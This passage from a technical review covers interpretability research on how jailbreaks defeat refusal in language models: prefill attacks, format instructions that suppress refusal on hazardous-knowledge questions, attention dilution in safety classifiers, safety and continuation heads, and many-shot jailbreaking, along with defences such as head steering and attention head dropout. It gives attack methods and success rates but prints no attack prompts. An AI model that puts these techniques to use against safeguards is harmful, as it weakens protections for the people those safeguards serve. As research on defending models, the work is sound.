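Yang and colleagues drew up one list of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "unable", and one list of words about harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". For each list, they used the lens to find the directions in each layer that make those words more likely. They then measured the cosine c between a hidden state and each direction, and put it on a common scale:

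z = (c − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of c over 500 harmless prompts and their answers, calculated separately for the assistant header and the answer tokens. A score of 0 is therefore the harmless average for that kind of position, and a score of 2 is two standard deviations above it.

The refusal and harm signals both fell as the model read further into a prefill, but the refusal signal fell faster. By the end of the prefill, it had dropped to about the harmless baseline. The harm signal was weaker than at the header but stayed above its own baseline, and it remained detectable while the model wrote the rest of the answer. The refusal signal recovered more strongly as the model wrote when an attack failed than when it succeeded. Yang and colleagues call this pattern refusal-state erosion. They plot both signals as curves but don't give figures for how far either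 fell.

The erosion accompanies a large change in behaviour. On one set of 313 harmful requests, a short prefill raised the attack success rate from 1.9% to 65.2% in Llama-3.1 8B, from zero to 77.3% in Qwen3.5 4B, and from zero to 82.7% in Gemma 4 E4B. A 500-token prefill taken from a harmful answer raised it to between 90% and 93% in all three. The Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models date from 2026, but both are small.

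Each new token has its own hidden state. "Erosion" means that the refusal signal is lower in the later states, not that a stored refusal decays. The model may still have the information behind the signal even where the signal is low. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a strong safety signal reappears when a fresh assistant header follows the harmful text.

The refusal signal is also closely tied to the words the model is about to write, because the lens measures how strongly a state favours words such as "sorry". The signal will be high almost by definition when the model is starting to refuse, and is likely to be low in the middle of a compliant answer. The curves therefore show how the signal fades, but they cannot establish that this causes the model to comply.

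Kwon's results suggest that measurements of this kind can depend on the wording of the prefill. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the projection onto the harm direction at the start of the answer was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with one. It fell even further when Kwon replaced the prefill with a harmless opening, to −0.11 if the opening expressed agreement and −0.82 if it didn't. The projection evidently depended on the words at that position, so the drop to 0.22 doesn't establish that the harm signal was lost, and Kwon kept the projection only as an illustration. The baseline that Yang and colleagues used comes from harmless answers to harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how far refusal would fall if a harmless opening followed a harmful request.

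### Putting the harm signal back

Kwon tested causes by changing hidden states while the model answered. In the basic experiment, where a prefill cut refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%, the harmful prompts that the model complied with averaged 0.975 on a harm probe. Harmful prompts without a prefill averaged 0.966, and harmless ones 0.055. The first two scores were almost certain to match, because the probe reads the state at the end of the prompt, before the prefill, and the model complied with nearly every harmful prompt. But the scores do show that the model internally represented the requests as harmful before it complied with them.

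Most answers without a refusal also contained harmful content. Kwon examined longer answers to 50 of the prompts, and 48 did not contain a refusal. An automatic rule found harmful instructions in 36 of these, and a manual reading found coherent harmful content in 45.

When the prefill is weak enough, the harmfulness of a prompt still influences whether the model refuses. In the weak-prefill experiment, the harm-probe score predicted which prompts the model would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72 across layers. Prompt length and the number of alarming words had almost no predictive value. Kwon concludes that the model still takes some account of harm, but a strong prefill overpowers that signal. The evidence is moderate because the experiment used only 70 prompts and did not control for topic or severity.

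If the harm signal is too weak at the tokens of the answer, adding it there should bring refusal back. Kwon tested this by adding only the harm direction at the tokens of the prefill and the answer. Overwriting the whole hidden state could not have tested it, because a harmless average state had restored refusal as completely as a harmful one. At layer 12, adding the harm direction restored refusal to 48%, while 24 random directions of the same length restored it to 14% on average. The gap was still 29 points when Kwon computed the direction from one set of prompts and tested it on another.

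The harm direction therefore had a real but partial effect. The random directions varied widely, and at least one restored 60%, more than the harm direction did. Some of the restored refusal must come from disturbing the continuation, whatever the direction.

Kwon then varied where in the answer the direction was applied and how strongly. The test covered 22 tokens, four from the prefill and 18 that the model generated.

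| Where the harm direction was added | Strength | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 3% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| All 22 tokens | 1 | 41% |
| All 22 tokens | 0.5 | 0% |

Adding it to the first half worked as well as adding it everywhere, while adding it to the second half had almost no effect, even at double strength. Adding it only at the onset of the answer restored just 9%. So the outcome depends on several early tokens, which refines the idea that refusal is decided at the first one. But "second half" here means roughly the eighth to the eighteenth generated token, so the test did not cover later paragraphs of a long answer.

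In a follow-up to the first-half result, Kwon added the direction only to tokens that the model had generated, and refusal was at most 3%. When the prefill was included, refusal was 57% in the same set of tests. The intervention thus works mainly by changing how the prefill affects later tokens. It is also less effective when the prefill commits the model more strongly to answering. Adding the direction restored refusal in 86% of cases after a very short prefill, but in only 6% to 12% after a longer one that promised a detailed answer.

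### Transplanting the refusing state

A single direction may capture only part of what differs between a model that is refusing and one that is complying. Kwon therefore computed the whole difference at layer 12, averaged over the early generated tokens:

d = mean(states without the prefill) − mean(states with the prefill)

Without the prefill the model refuses, so d points from complying towards refusing. Kwon computed d from 260 harmful prompts and added it to the early part of the answers to 100 others, with the prefill still in place. Refusal rose from about zero to 74%. A random vector of the same length restored no refusals. Adding d over the whole answer gave 78%, hardly more than the early part alone, and adding it only at the onset gave 13%. In Phi-3-mini, a model from another family, adding d to the early part restored 69% and the random vector 2%.

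The transplant had much less effect on harmless prompts, where refusal rose only from 12% to 18%, so d does not simply force a refusal regardless of the prompt. It appears to work together with something specific to harmful requests, which later layers can still read from the prompt's unchanged states.

It is less clear what d contains. The model writes a refusal without the prefill and a compliant answer with it, so d must include the difference between those two texts. Adding d may act much like telling the model that its answer so far has been a refusal, and a model in that position tends to keep refusing, as the base models with refusal openings did. The random vector shows that the effect does not come from disturbance alone, but it does not test this possibility. A vector taken from some other change in the text would have been a stricter control.

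### Cutting the answer off from its opening

These experiments add something to the model's states. Kwon instead removed a connection. Generated tokens can keep using information from the prefill through attention, and Kwon blocked this without directly changing anything else.

An attention head gives each earlier token a score s and converts the scores into weights in proportion to exp(s). Kwon added ln(1 − λ) to the scores of the prefill tokens, which multiplies their weights by 1 − λ before all the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Setting λ = 1 reduces these weights to zero, which removes attention to the prefill, and λ = 0.5 halves them. The early cut applied to the first nine generation steps, in every layer and head.

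As a control, Kwon picked a set of other tokens in each prompt that together received almost the same amount of attention from these early tokens as the prefill did. Cutting a random stretch of text could have removed much more attention, because the prefill received only about 8% and some formatting tokens received far more.

| Connection removed | Refusal | Answers with harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
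| None | 3% | 51% |
| Early answer to prefill | 24% | 18% |
| Early answer to prefill, half strength | 3% | 49% |
| Later answer to prefill | 4% | 53% |
| Whole answer to prefill | 29% | 3% |
| Early answer to other tokens, same amount of attention | 1% | 50% |

The early cut raised refusal by 21 percentage points more than the control did (95% interval 12 to 30). Phi-3-mini gave nearly the same result, 25% against 1%. On harmless prompts, the cut raised refusal only from zero to 4%. The prefill therefore does more than set the first word. Compliance also depends partly on the model continuing to read the prefill while it writes the next several tokens.

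The cut cannot affect the first generated token, because the model predicts that token from the hidden state of the last prefill token. The cut therefore tests only how the prefill keeps an answer going after it has started. This may be one reason most answers still did not turn into refusals.

When the whole answer was cut off from the prefill, only 3% of answers gave harmful instructions and 29% refused, so about two-thirds did neither by these automatic counts. If the prefill worked by suppressing a refusal that was ready to return, removing its influence should have produced mostly refusals, but many answers dropped the harmful content without refusing.

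### The same test in a model that never learned to refuse

The effect of the cut has two possible explanations. The prefill might actively suppress a refusal mechanism, which returns when the link is gone. Or the model might just be continuing the text in front of it, as any language model does, and refuse by default once that text stops influencing it. Both explanations predict that a safety-trained model will refuse more after the cut.

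A base model separates them because it has no trained refusal to suppress. Kwon ran the same early cut on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and counted harmful content instead of refusals. The cut lowered the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%. The matched control left it at 64%, and a cut to the later part of the answer hardly changed it. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30% with the early cut and to 66% with the control.

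The harmful answer thus depends on early attention to its opening even where there is no refusal to overcome. This suggests that a prefill works mainly through ordinary continuation, which agrees with the older finding that models with no safety training tend to continue toxic openings with toxic text. Another of Kwon's tests also supports this explanation. When the reply to a harmful request was forced to open by agreeing to a harmless task instead, the model almost never refused, but none of its answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the usual prefill. Words of agreement were therefore enough to prevent a refusal, but a harmful answer also required an opening that left the harmful request as the task to continue.

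The comparison with the base model shows that ordinary continuation can produce the dependence, but it does not rule out some additional suppression in the safety-trained model. The two models also received the request in different formats, because the base model had no chat template.

Kwon found a small effect that does seem to come from safety training. For each early token, the cut takes probability away from the compliant continuation, and the question is how much of it goes to words that open a refusal:

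share = (gain in refusal probability) / (loss in compliance probability)

The share of lost compliance that went to refusal was 0.24 in the safety-trained model and 0.03 in the base model. Compliance fell by 5.6 percentage points in the safety-trained model, so refusal rose by only a little over one. Training therefore seems to add a tendency to refuse, which takes effect when the compliant continuation weakens. Kwon notes that the measurement cannot show whether the prefill was suppressing this tendency or the model simply falls back on refusal when it has no better continuation.

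The MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, passed on the general effect but not this pull. Kwon recorded their inputs with the link to the prefill cut, then inserted only those inputs into a run with the link intact. The probability of compliance fell by 21 points in the safety-trained model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 for the matched controls. Refusal rose by about a quarter of a point.

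An earlier version of this test appeared to show a much larger effect. Adding the average difference between MLP outputs with and without the prefill restored refusal to 47% in the safety-trained model. Kwon discounted that result because adding such a difference shows that the outputs contain information about refusing, not that the MLPs compute the decision. The same caution applies to the transplant that restored 74%, since it also added an average difference between refusing and complying.

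All these causal results come from one independent researcher working with small open models. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, with some repeated on Phi-3-mini, and nearly all the harmful prompts came from AdvBench. The researcher counted refusals by phrase matching, although a separate count of harmful content moved in the opposite direction from the refusal count throughout.

The results were already less clear in the 7-billion-parameter chat model. The prefill reduced its refusals only to 24%, and with the early cut they stood at 20%. The early cut did eliminate harmful instructions, which appeared in 23% of responses under the matched control. At this size, then, harmful answers still depended on the opening, but the early cut no longer restored refusal. Kwon did not test models above 14 billion parameters, and the largest model tested received only the basic prefill test and a search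 for layers essential to refusal.

### Refusal can disappear without any harmful wording

If ordinary continuation explains most of the effect, context could suppress refusal without containing harm or agreement, as long as it made some other next token very likely. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests this with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers gave Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question in its original form, with an instruction to answer with a single letter, and again as an open question without the options.

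The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions that Llama had refused more than half the time in open form. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused. The main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. For the questions that Llama usually refused when open, showing the options without this instruction left the probability of "I", its usual first word in a refusal, at about 0.5. Adding the instruction reduced it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The result was the same with three wordings of the instruction and with the instruction in either the system prompt or the user's message.

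Inside the model, the two formats looked different well before the output. The researchers used a tuned lens, which is related to the Jacobian lens and learns a separate translation for each layer by matching the model's final predictions. In Llama, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11 when the question was open. In the multiple-choice format it stayed near zero, and the probability of the correct letter rose suddenly between layers 15 and 18. At layer 11, questions that the model usually refused had a cosine with the refusal direction of about 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and less than 0.04 in multiple-choice form, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts. In Qwen, the differences in cosine were much smaller, and the model had refused few questions to begin with.

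The researchers also removed the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most directly to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. Refusal did not return in Qwen.

They interpret this as evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal. The order of the layers supports a narrower conclusion. The removed heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31, but the refusal signal was already low at layer 11, and a later layer cannot affect an earlier one at the same token. These heads may compete with refusal in determining the next word, but they cannot have caused the weak refusal signal at layer 11.

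The study nevertheless shows that an instruction about format, with no harmful content and no promise to help, can remove most refusals. As in Kwon's explanation of prefills, the context strongly favours a continuation that leaves no room for a refusal.

Unlike a prefill, the format instruction comes before the answer begins. In the system prompt it even comes before the question, so it can change the states that represent the question. A single letter also reveals less than a written explanation, so the models may have treated the multiple-choice version as a less harmful request, which would also produce a weak refusal signal. The study did not measure a separate harm signal, so its results don't show whether recognition of harm fell along with refusal.

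## How attention moves away from the harmful request

When Kwon blocked attention from the answer to a prefill, refusal partly returned in small models. An attention head's weights sum to one, so attention to a prefill leaves less for other tokens, including the harmful request. Prior context might therefore weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request, even while the hidden states at the request still mark it as harmful.

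### How a fixed total divides among tokens

A head gets its weights by applying the softmax function to its token scores s:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a harmful request fills ten tokens with a score of 2 each, and 100 other tokens have a score of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the request receives 73.9 / (73.9 + 100), or 42% of the attention. With 1,000 other tokens, its share falls to 73.9 / 1,073.9, or 7%. This effect, called dilution, occurs even though the head's scores for the request are unchanged. For the request to keep 42% of the attention in the longer text, each of its tokens would need a score of about 4.3.

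Attention to the request can also fall when the prompt's length stays the same. If the 100 other tokens each had a score of 1 instead of 0, the request's share would drop from 42% to 21%. A measured fall in attention may therefore come from the amount of added text or from its content.

A model may still use information from the harmful request when the request receives only a small share of attention. Tokens between the request and the answer, such as those in the assistant header, may already contain the relevant information, and the model can attend to them instead. Attention weights alone are therefore weak evidence of what information a model uses.

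### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the harmful part of a prompt loses when an attacker surrounds it with other text. They call the words that express the harmful aim the unsafe prototype. For each head, they added up the weights that the last input token gives to those words, just before the model produces its first word. They then divided this total by the total for the same words standing alone:

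attention rate = attention with the added context / attention without it

A rate of 0.3 means that the head gives the harmful words 30% of the attention it gave them originally.

The study used 100 requests from AdvBench and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the added context was a 60-token string that an algorithm gradually changed to make compliance more likely. In Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate was about 0.8 at the start and 0.3 at the end. Because the string stayed the same length, length can explain only the initial drop from 1 to 0.8, and the rest came from the string's content.

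Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with prompts that reframe the request and with prompts that contain eight examples of compliance. It is hard to trace how such a prompt goes from failing to succeeding, so they started with successful prompts and replaced some or all of the added context with a meaningless placeholder. The more of the original context they kept, the higher the attack success rate and the lower the attention rate.

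This experiment also kept length constant, but it compared meaningful text with a repeated placeholder. It did not test harmless examples, which might have drawn as much attention away from the request as harmful ones. The result is also only a correlation, because attention to the request and refusal both fell as the researchers left more of the attack in place, and one drop may not have caused the other.

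To test whether restoring attention helps, Hu and colleagues divided the scores of the prompt tokens by a number T below 1 before the softmax, while keeping the total attention to the prompt unchanged. This sharpens the distribution, shifting attention toward the tokens with the highest scores. With T = 0.5, the request in the 1,000-token example has a score of 4 instead of 2, and its share rises from 7% to 35%. But if the added context outscores the request, the request loses even more attention.

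The researchers tested sharpening on prompts that had all succeeded against the undefended models. The attack success rate fell from 100% to an average of 51%, ranging from 28% in Gemma to 75% in Mistral 7B. Sharpening also made answers to ordinary instructions slightly worse. A judge preferred 80.7% of them to an older model's answers, compared with 83.2% without sharpening.

Half the attacks failed, but the classifier counted harmful answers, not refusals, so it isn't clear that refusal returned. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening might instead concentrate attention on the added context, so that the model doesn't detect the harmful aim and fails to carry it out. A more direct test would raise attention to the harmful words alone and count refusals.

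*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides some causal evidence from the opposite intervention. It describes an attempt to stop four Llama models from refusing harmless requests by reducing their attention to the words that triggered refusal. The models complied more often with harmless requests, but also with unsafe ones. The method also included a small direct change to the models' output scores, so reduced attention may not explain the whole increase.

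The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024.

### Dilution by harmless text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested safety classifiers on much longer texts. These models label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe, usually to protect a separate chat model. They don't refuse requests, so the experiments test whether models recognize harm rather than whether they refuse.

The researchers surrounded short passages from 17 existing test sets with harmless Wikipedia text, for a total length of about 250 to 32,000 words. Across 15 classifiers, the share of unsafe passages detected fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest. Accuracy on safe passages fell by only 1.3 percentage points on average. The classifiers had mostly become more likely to answer "safe", although four also gave many unusable outputs at the longest length, which counted as errors.

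To separate length from dilution, Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, so length reduced detection even without harmless text. The loss was 17.9 points, compared with 50.9 when harmless text was present. The control may understate the effect of length, because each extra copy also gives the classifier more evidence of harm.

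They measured attention in six of the classifiers, from the last token before the verdict and averaged over all heads and layers. As the harmless text grew, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When they lengthened the input with copies of the unsafe passage instead, attention to the unsafe text rose slightly, which was almost guaranteed because the input contained nothing else except formatting. The classifiers still missed more of these repeated passages at greater lengths, so a loss of attention to harmful text can't explain those misses.

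The total length grew 128-fold, so attention to the unsafe passage fell much less than the passage's share of the words. The heads still gave it more attention per word than the harmless text, but there was so much harmless text that total attention to the passage fell.

Lower attention also went with a weaker preference for the "unsafe" label. Across the six classifiers and eight lengths, the correlation was 0.65 after accounting for length. Chen and colleagues warn that other variables could explain this, so they also ran interventions on texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words:

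| Intervention | Change in detection of unsafe passages |
|---|---|
| Hide the harmless text | +22.5 points |
| Hide the passage and keep an equal amount of harmless text | −23.8 points |
| Multiply attention to the passage by 8 in selected heads | +6.4 points |
| Do the same in random heads | −0.3 to −0.1 points |

The selected heads were the 5% that most consistently attended more to the unsafe passage than to the surrounding text. Strengthening their attention had an effect, but a small one compared with hiding the harmless text, so attention in those heads is evidently only part of the problem.

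Splitting the text worked better than sharpening the selected heads. Chen and colleagues had the classifiers judge each 256-word piece separately and flagged the whole text if any piece looked unsafe. On the longest texts, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe passages found with the share of flags that are correct, from 40.2 to 78.1. Sharpening raised it to 56.2 at best. The score for the shortest texts, without splitting, was 82.7. Most of the failure on long texts is therefore reversible, and the classifiers can still recognise the unsafe passage when less text surrounds it.

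The kind of harmless text mattered less than the amount. Detection was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the surrounding text was on a related topic than when it was random. Between the shortest and longest texts, detection in the six classifiers fell by 41.3 points with real chat conversations as filler and by 34.7 points with computer code. The position of the harmful passage had a larger effect than the kind of filler. In prompts of about 16,000 words, classifiers detected passages near the beginning or end 30.9 points more often than those in the middle.

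### Long reasoning and short prefills

In chat models, attention to a harmful instruction can also fall in ways that dilution cannot explain. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) compares attention to a harmful instruction with attention to a harmless puzzle in the same prompt. The ratio of the first to the second fell as the model's own harmless reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

Extra tokens alone would not change this ratio. They enlarge the sum at the bottom of the softmax formula, but that sum is the same for both passages and cancels out:

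attention to instruction / attention to puzzle = Σ exp(s) over the instruction / Σ exp(s) over the puzzle

The fall means the model scored the instruction lower relative to the puzzle. One plausible reason is that the model needs information about the puzzle to solve it. The measurement doesn't show that this shift caused the model to comply.

Dilution explains the effect of short prefills even less well. Adding five tokens with a score of 0 to the 100-token example reduces the request's share of attention only from 42% to 41%. In Kwon's experiments, only about 8% of attention from the early answer went to the prefill, yet the prefill reversed almost every refusal. A short prefill must therefore work mainly through what its own tokens contribute, or by changing how later tokens score the request. An average over all heads might also hide a large change in a few important ones.

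### Safety heads and continuation heads

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, searched for such heads in Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared two versions of each harmful prompt, with the same short phrase of agreement in different places. The models usually refused when the phrase was part of the user's message, but complied much more often when it was prefilled as the start of their answer.

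The researchers then used path patching, copying the activity of one attention head at a time between the two versions and measuring how much this changed the next-token probabilities. Most heads made little difference. In Llama-2, which has 32 layers, the influential ones were mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27.

Path patching identifies influential heads but doesn't show whether they raise or lower the attack success rate. To find out, Deng and colleagues set the output of each of the ten most influential heads to zero. If the attack success rate rose, they called the head a safety head, and if it fell, a continuation head. They then removed or amplified several heads of the same type at once. The table shows the attack success rate in Llama-2 when the answer begins with a prefill.

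| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads amplified fivefold | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Three continuation heads amplified fivefold | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Three safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Three continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Three random heads removed | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

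These results are causal, but the removal results partly follow from how the researchers labelled the heads. The amplification results are better confirmation of the labels, but they show what the heads can do at five times their normal strength, not how much they ordinarily contribute. Removing the three continuation heads prevented only 30% of the successful attacks on AdvBench and a smaller share on the other two sets, so most of the compliance must have depended on something else.

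The experiments also changed what the heads add to the hidden state, but not which tokens they attend to. Continuation heads may attend to the prefill while safety heads attend to the request, but the results do not establish this. The results are stronger evidence that continuation and refusal compete than that attention shifts away from the request.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether safety heads help a model recognise harm or carry out a refusal. They used a version of Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task, in which the model answers "Yes" if a request is harmful and "No" if it isn't. The heads seem to support recognition of harm, since removing them from Llama-2 reduced the share of AdvBench requests it called harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%, and amplifying them fivefold raised it to 96.2%.

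In Qwen2.5, removing the safety heads left the share at 97.1%, and amplifying them fivefold reduced it to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues conclude that these heads produce refusal, because a stronger tendency to refuse would push the model towards "No" even when the correct answer is "Yes". But strong amplification might also have damaged the model's judgement in general. The results on harmless requests can't rule this out, because the correct answer there was already "No".

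### Steering with the difference between heads

Deng and colleagues turned the competition between heads into a steering method, which they call head competition steering. For each new token, they run the model three times on the same text: once normally, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified. Each run gives a score z to every possible next token. They combine the scores as follows:

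z = z_normal + α (z_safety − z_continuation)

The method then chooses the token with the highest combined score. Suppose a token that opens a refusal has scores of 1, 2 and 0.5 in the three runs, and a token that continues the harmful answer has scores of 3, 2.5 and 3.5. The normal model would choose the harmful token. With α = 2, the refusal token gets 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 and the harmful one gets 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, so the model starts to refuse.

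The researchers amplified the heads threefold and set α to 3 for Llama-2 and 2 for Qwen2.5. On JailbreakBench, the attack success rate fell from 26% to 11% in Llama-2 and from 36% to 9% in Qwen2.5. On MaliciousInstruct, it fell from 58% to 10% in Llama-2 and from 68% to 7% in Qwen2.5. Steering with random heads made little difference, with rates between 24% and 67% across the four tests, so the reduction depends on which heads the method uses.

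Steering hardly affected Llama-2's general ability, but it lowered Qwen2.5's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 72.5% to 61.6%. It also takes more compute because the model must run three times per token. Deng and colleagues avoided both problems by training a copy of each model to imitate the steered one. The trained Qwen2.5 needed only one run per token, scored 71.9% on IFEval and had attack success rates of 8% and 5%.

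The reported rates are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose α by comparing results on the same two sets of requests they used for the final test. They also limited answers to 32 tokens, so they could not see whether a model that began by refusing later complied. They did not report whether steering increased refusal of harmless requests. Llama-2 was released in 2023 and Qwen2.5 in 2024.

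### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and this text becomes prior context for the answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal signal through the chain of thought. They trained a probe to distinguish hidden states that lead to refusals from those that lead to ordinary answers, then applied it at every token.

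In models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal signal rose as they reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off, often about as high as in safer models. It dropped sharply in the last few tokens, mostly formatting that marks the end of the reasoning. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. The probe was trained on refusals from AdvBench and ordinary answers from harmless conversations, so it may partly detect harm instead of refusal. The high signal during reasoning is therefore better evidence that the models recognised harm than that they were about to refuse.

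To find the source of the drop, Yin and colleagues gave the probe the output of one attention head at a time at those final tokens. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the probe's score away from refusal. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads. Removing 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. Before any change, the rate on JailbreakBench was 32.0% in a model with 8 billion parameters and 31.2% in one with 7 billion.

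The researchers chose these heads because they lowered the probe's score, so the score was expected to rise when they were removed. The fall in harmful answers is more informative because the probe was not used to judge the answers. It shows that the heads influence compliance, although the method does not identify which earlier text they attended to.

When the researchers cut the reasoning off early and made the model answer, the refusal signal dropped less and the model refused more often. The reasoning text therefore contributes to the failure, which agrees with the results on harmless puzzles. But cutting the reasoning short changes both the length and the content of the context, so the test can't separate their effects.

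Yin and colleagues caution that one attention head may serve several purposes, so removing it can harm other abilities. Models can also compensate for missing parts, so the effect of removing a head can understate what it normally does. Yin and colleagues did not generate answers with 10% of the heads removed, because the text might have become incoherent.

### How many heads refusal depends on

Researchers disagree about how few heads are essential to refusal. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes an early method from Zhou and colleagues, who measured how much the probability of refusal fell when they removed each head. They then built a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that most increased the total effect, and concluded that safety often depends on a few heads.

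Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, reached a similar conclusion with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. They scored each head by the size of its output's projection onto that direction:

score = |o · r̂|

For each harmful prompt, the researchers removed the attention heads with the highest scores. The scoring formula ignores the sign of the projection, so it can also select heads that push against refusal. After the removals, the share of harmful answers rose substantially in Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen2, all from 2023 or 2024. In one example, Llama-3 gave a detailed harmful answer after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads. After about 200 removals, the models often produced very short or incoherent text. Qwen also replied more often that it didn't understand the question as more heads were removed, and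 did so in 46% of cases after 200 removals.

Other experiments suggest that far fewer or far more heads are involved. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that changing the output of just eight heads raised the attack success rate in Llama-3 8B from zero to over 95%, and that changing random heads had much less effect. *First Token Matters* (2026) selects 200 safety heads in a model of similar size.

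*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) removed up to 20 of the heads most associated with safety from Mistral, Llama-3 and Gemma, which ended at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals. Kwon also found no small set of heads essential to refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Removing heads left refusal unchanged, and removing the attention layers that did affect it made the model produce nonsense, even for harmless prompts. In a 14-billion-parameter model, removing attention from each of the 40 layers in turn substantially reduced refusal only at the input layer, where it also made answers less coherent.

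Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between changing a head and removing it. An experimenter can control refusal by adding a strong signal to a few heads, even if the model would still refuse without them. The starting point also matters, because Deng and colleagues removed heads when a prefill had already made some requests succeed, so a small change could make others succeed too. The tests that found little effect used plain requests, which the models refused much more reliably.

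A search limited to attention heads would also miss part of the path from detecting harm to refusing. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports that removing heads that detect harm weakened the contribution of later heads that produce refusal. Removing certain MLP neurons between the two sets of heads weakened it even more.

*Attention Is Where You Attack* found that removing up to 20 heads had almost no effect, but redirecting attention in the layers that contained them led Mistral to comply with 36% of harmful requests and Llama-3 with 30%. This may be because a removed head adds nothing to the hidden state, while a redirected head adds information from whatever it now attends to. When attention moves away from safety-related text, the information added from elsewhere may matter more than the information lost. However, the redirection affected whole layers, so the comparison does not isolate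 the same heads.

### Training safety into more heads

If refusal relies heavily on a few attention heads, training might make it more robust by involving more of them. Huang and colleagues tested this with a method they call attention head dropout. They trained the model on 256 harmful instructions and its own responses to them, randomly switching off half the heads in every layer so that it could not rely on the same ones each time. They doubled the output of the remaining heads to keep the overall strength about the same, and left every head on for harmless instructions so that the model would stay useful.

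After this training, removing the most important heads increased harmful answers much more gradually. This suggests that the models now relied on more heads, but the test closely resembles the training, in which the models were trained to refuse with half their heads missing.

The trained models also resisted attacks that leave the heads in place. Before training, the harmful answer rate across four kinds of attack was between 38% and 100%, and it fell to 2% or less in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen. Qwen2 improved less consistently, with rates between 0.7% and 21%. Refusal of harmless but difficult requests rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models. General ability stayed about the same.

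It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from spreading safety across heads, because Huang and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, which had received no extra safety training. Qi and colleagues had already made Llama-2 more resistant by training it on 256 harmful examples with all its heads active, although their examples taught it to recover from harmful openings. Training the same models on Huang and colleagues' data with and without dropout would show how much the dropout contributes.

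## How examples of compliance in the prompt weaken refusal

Unlike a prefill, example exchanges can change the hidden states of the request itself. After many examples of compliance, a model may therefore already represent the same request differently when its answer begins.

### More examples, more compliance

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested prompts containing up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently produced harmful answers. In a separate test, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt a malevolent personality.

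The increase was regular enough to predict. With n examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful response followed a power law:

−E[ log P(harmful response | n examples) ] = C · n^(−α) + K

A larger C makes the response less likely at any given number of examples, a larger α makes extra examples more effective, and K is the lower limit of the response's negative log-probability. If C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is zero, the response's probability is 1.8% with 4 examples, 13.5% with 16 and 37% with 64. If safety training doubles C, reaching the same three probabilities takes 16, 64 and 256 examples, so the training makes the attack four times as long but doesn't prevent it.

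Anil and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Supervised training and reinforcement learning made harmful responses less likely at the start but did not reduce α. Training a model specifically to refuse such prompts only delayed the effect. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the same work, reports better results from classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model, which in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

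Performance on harmless tasks also improved as a power law in the number of examples. Anil and colleagues therefore suggest that the attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples without changing its weights. If so, removing the vulnerability could also weaken this useful ability. The similar curves are only modest evidence for a shared mechanism, because Anil and colleagues describe two different mechanisms that would each produce a power law.

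### The same request drifts towards the harmless side

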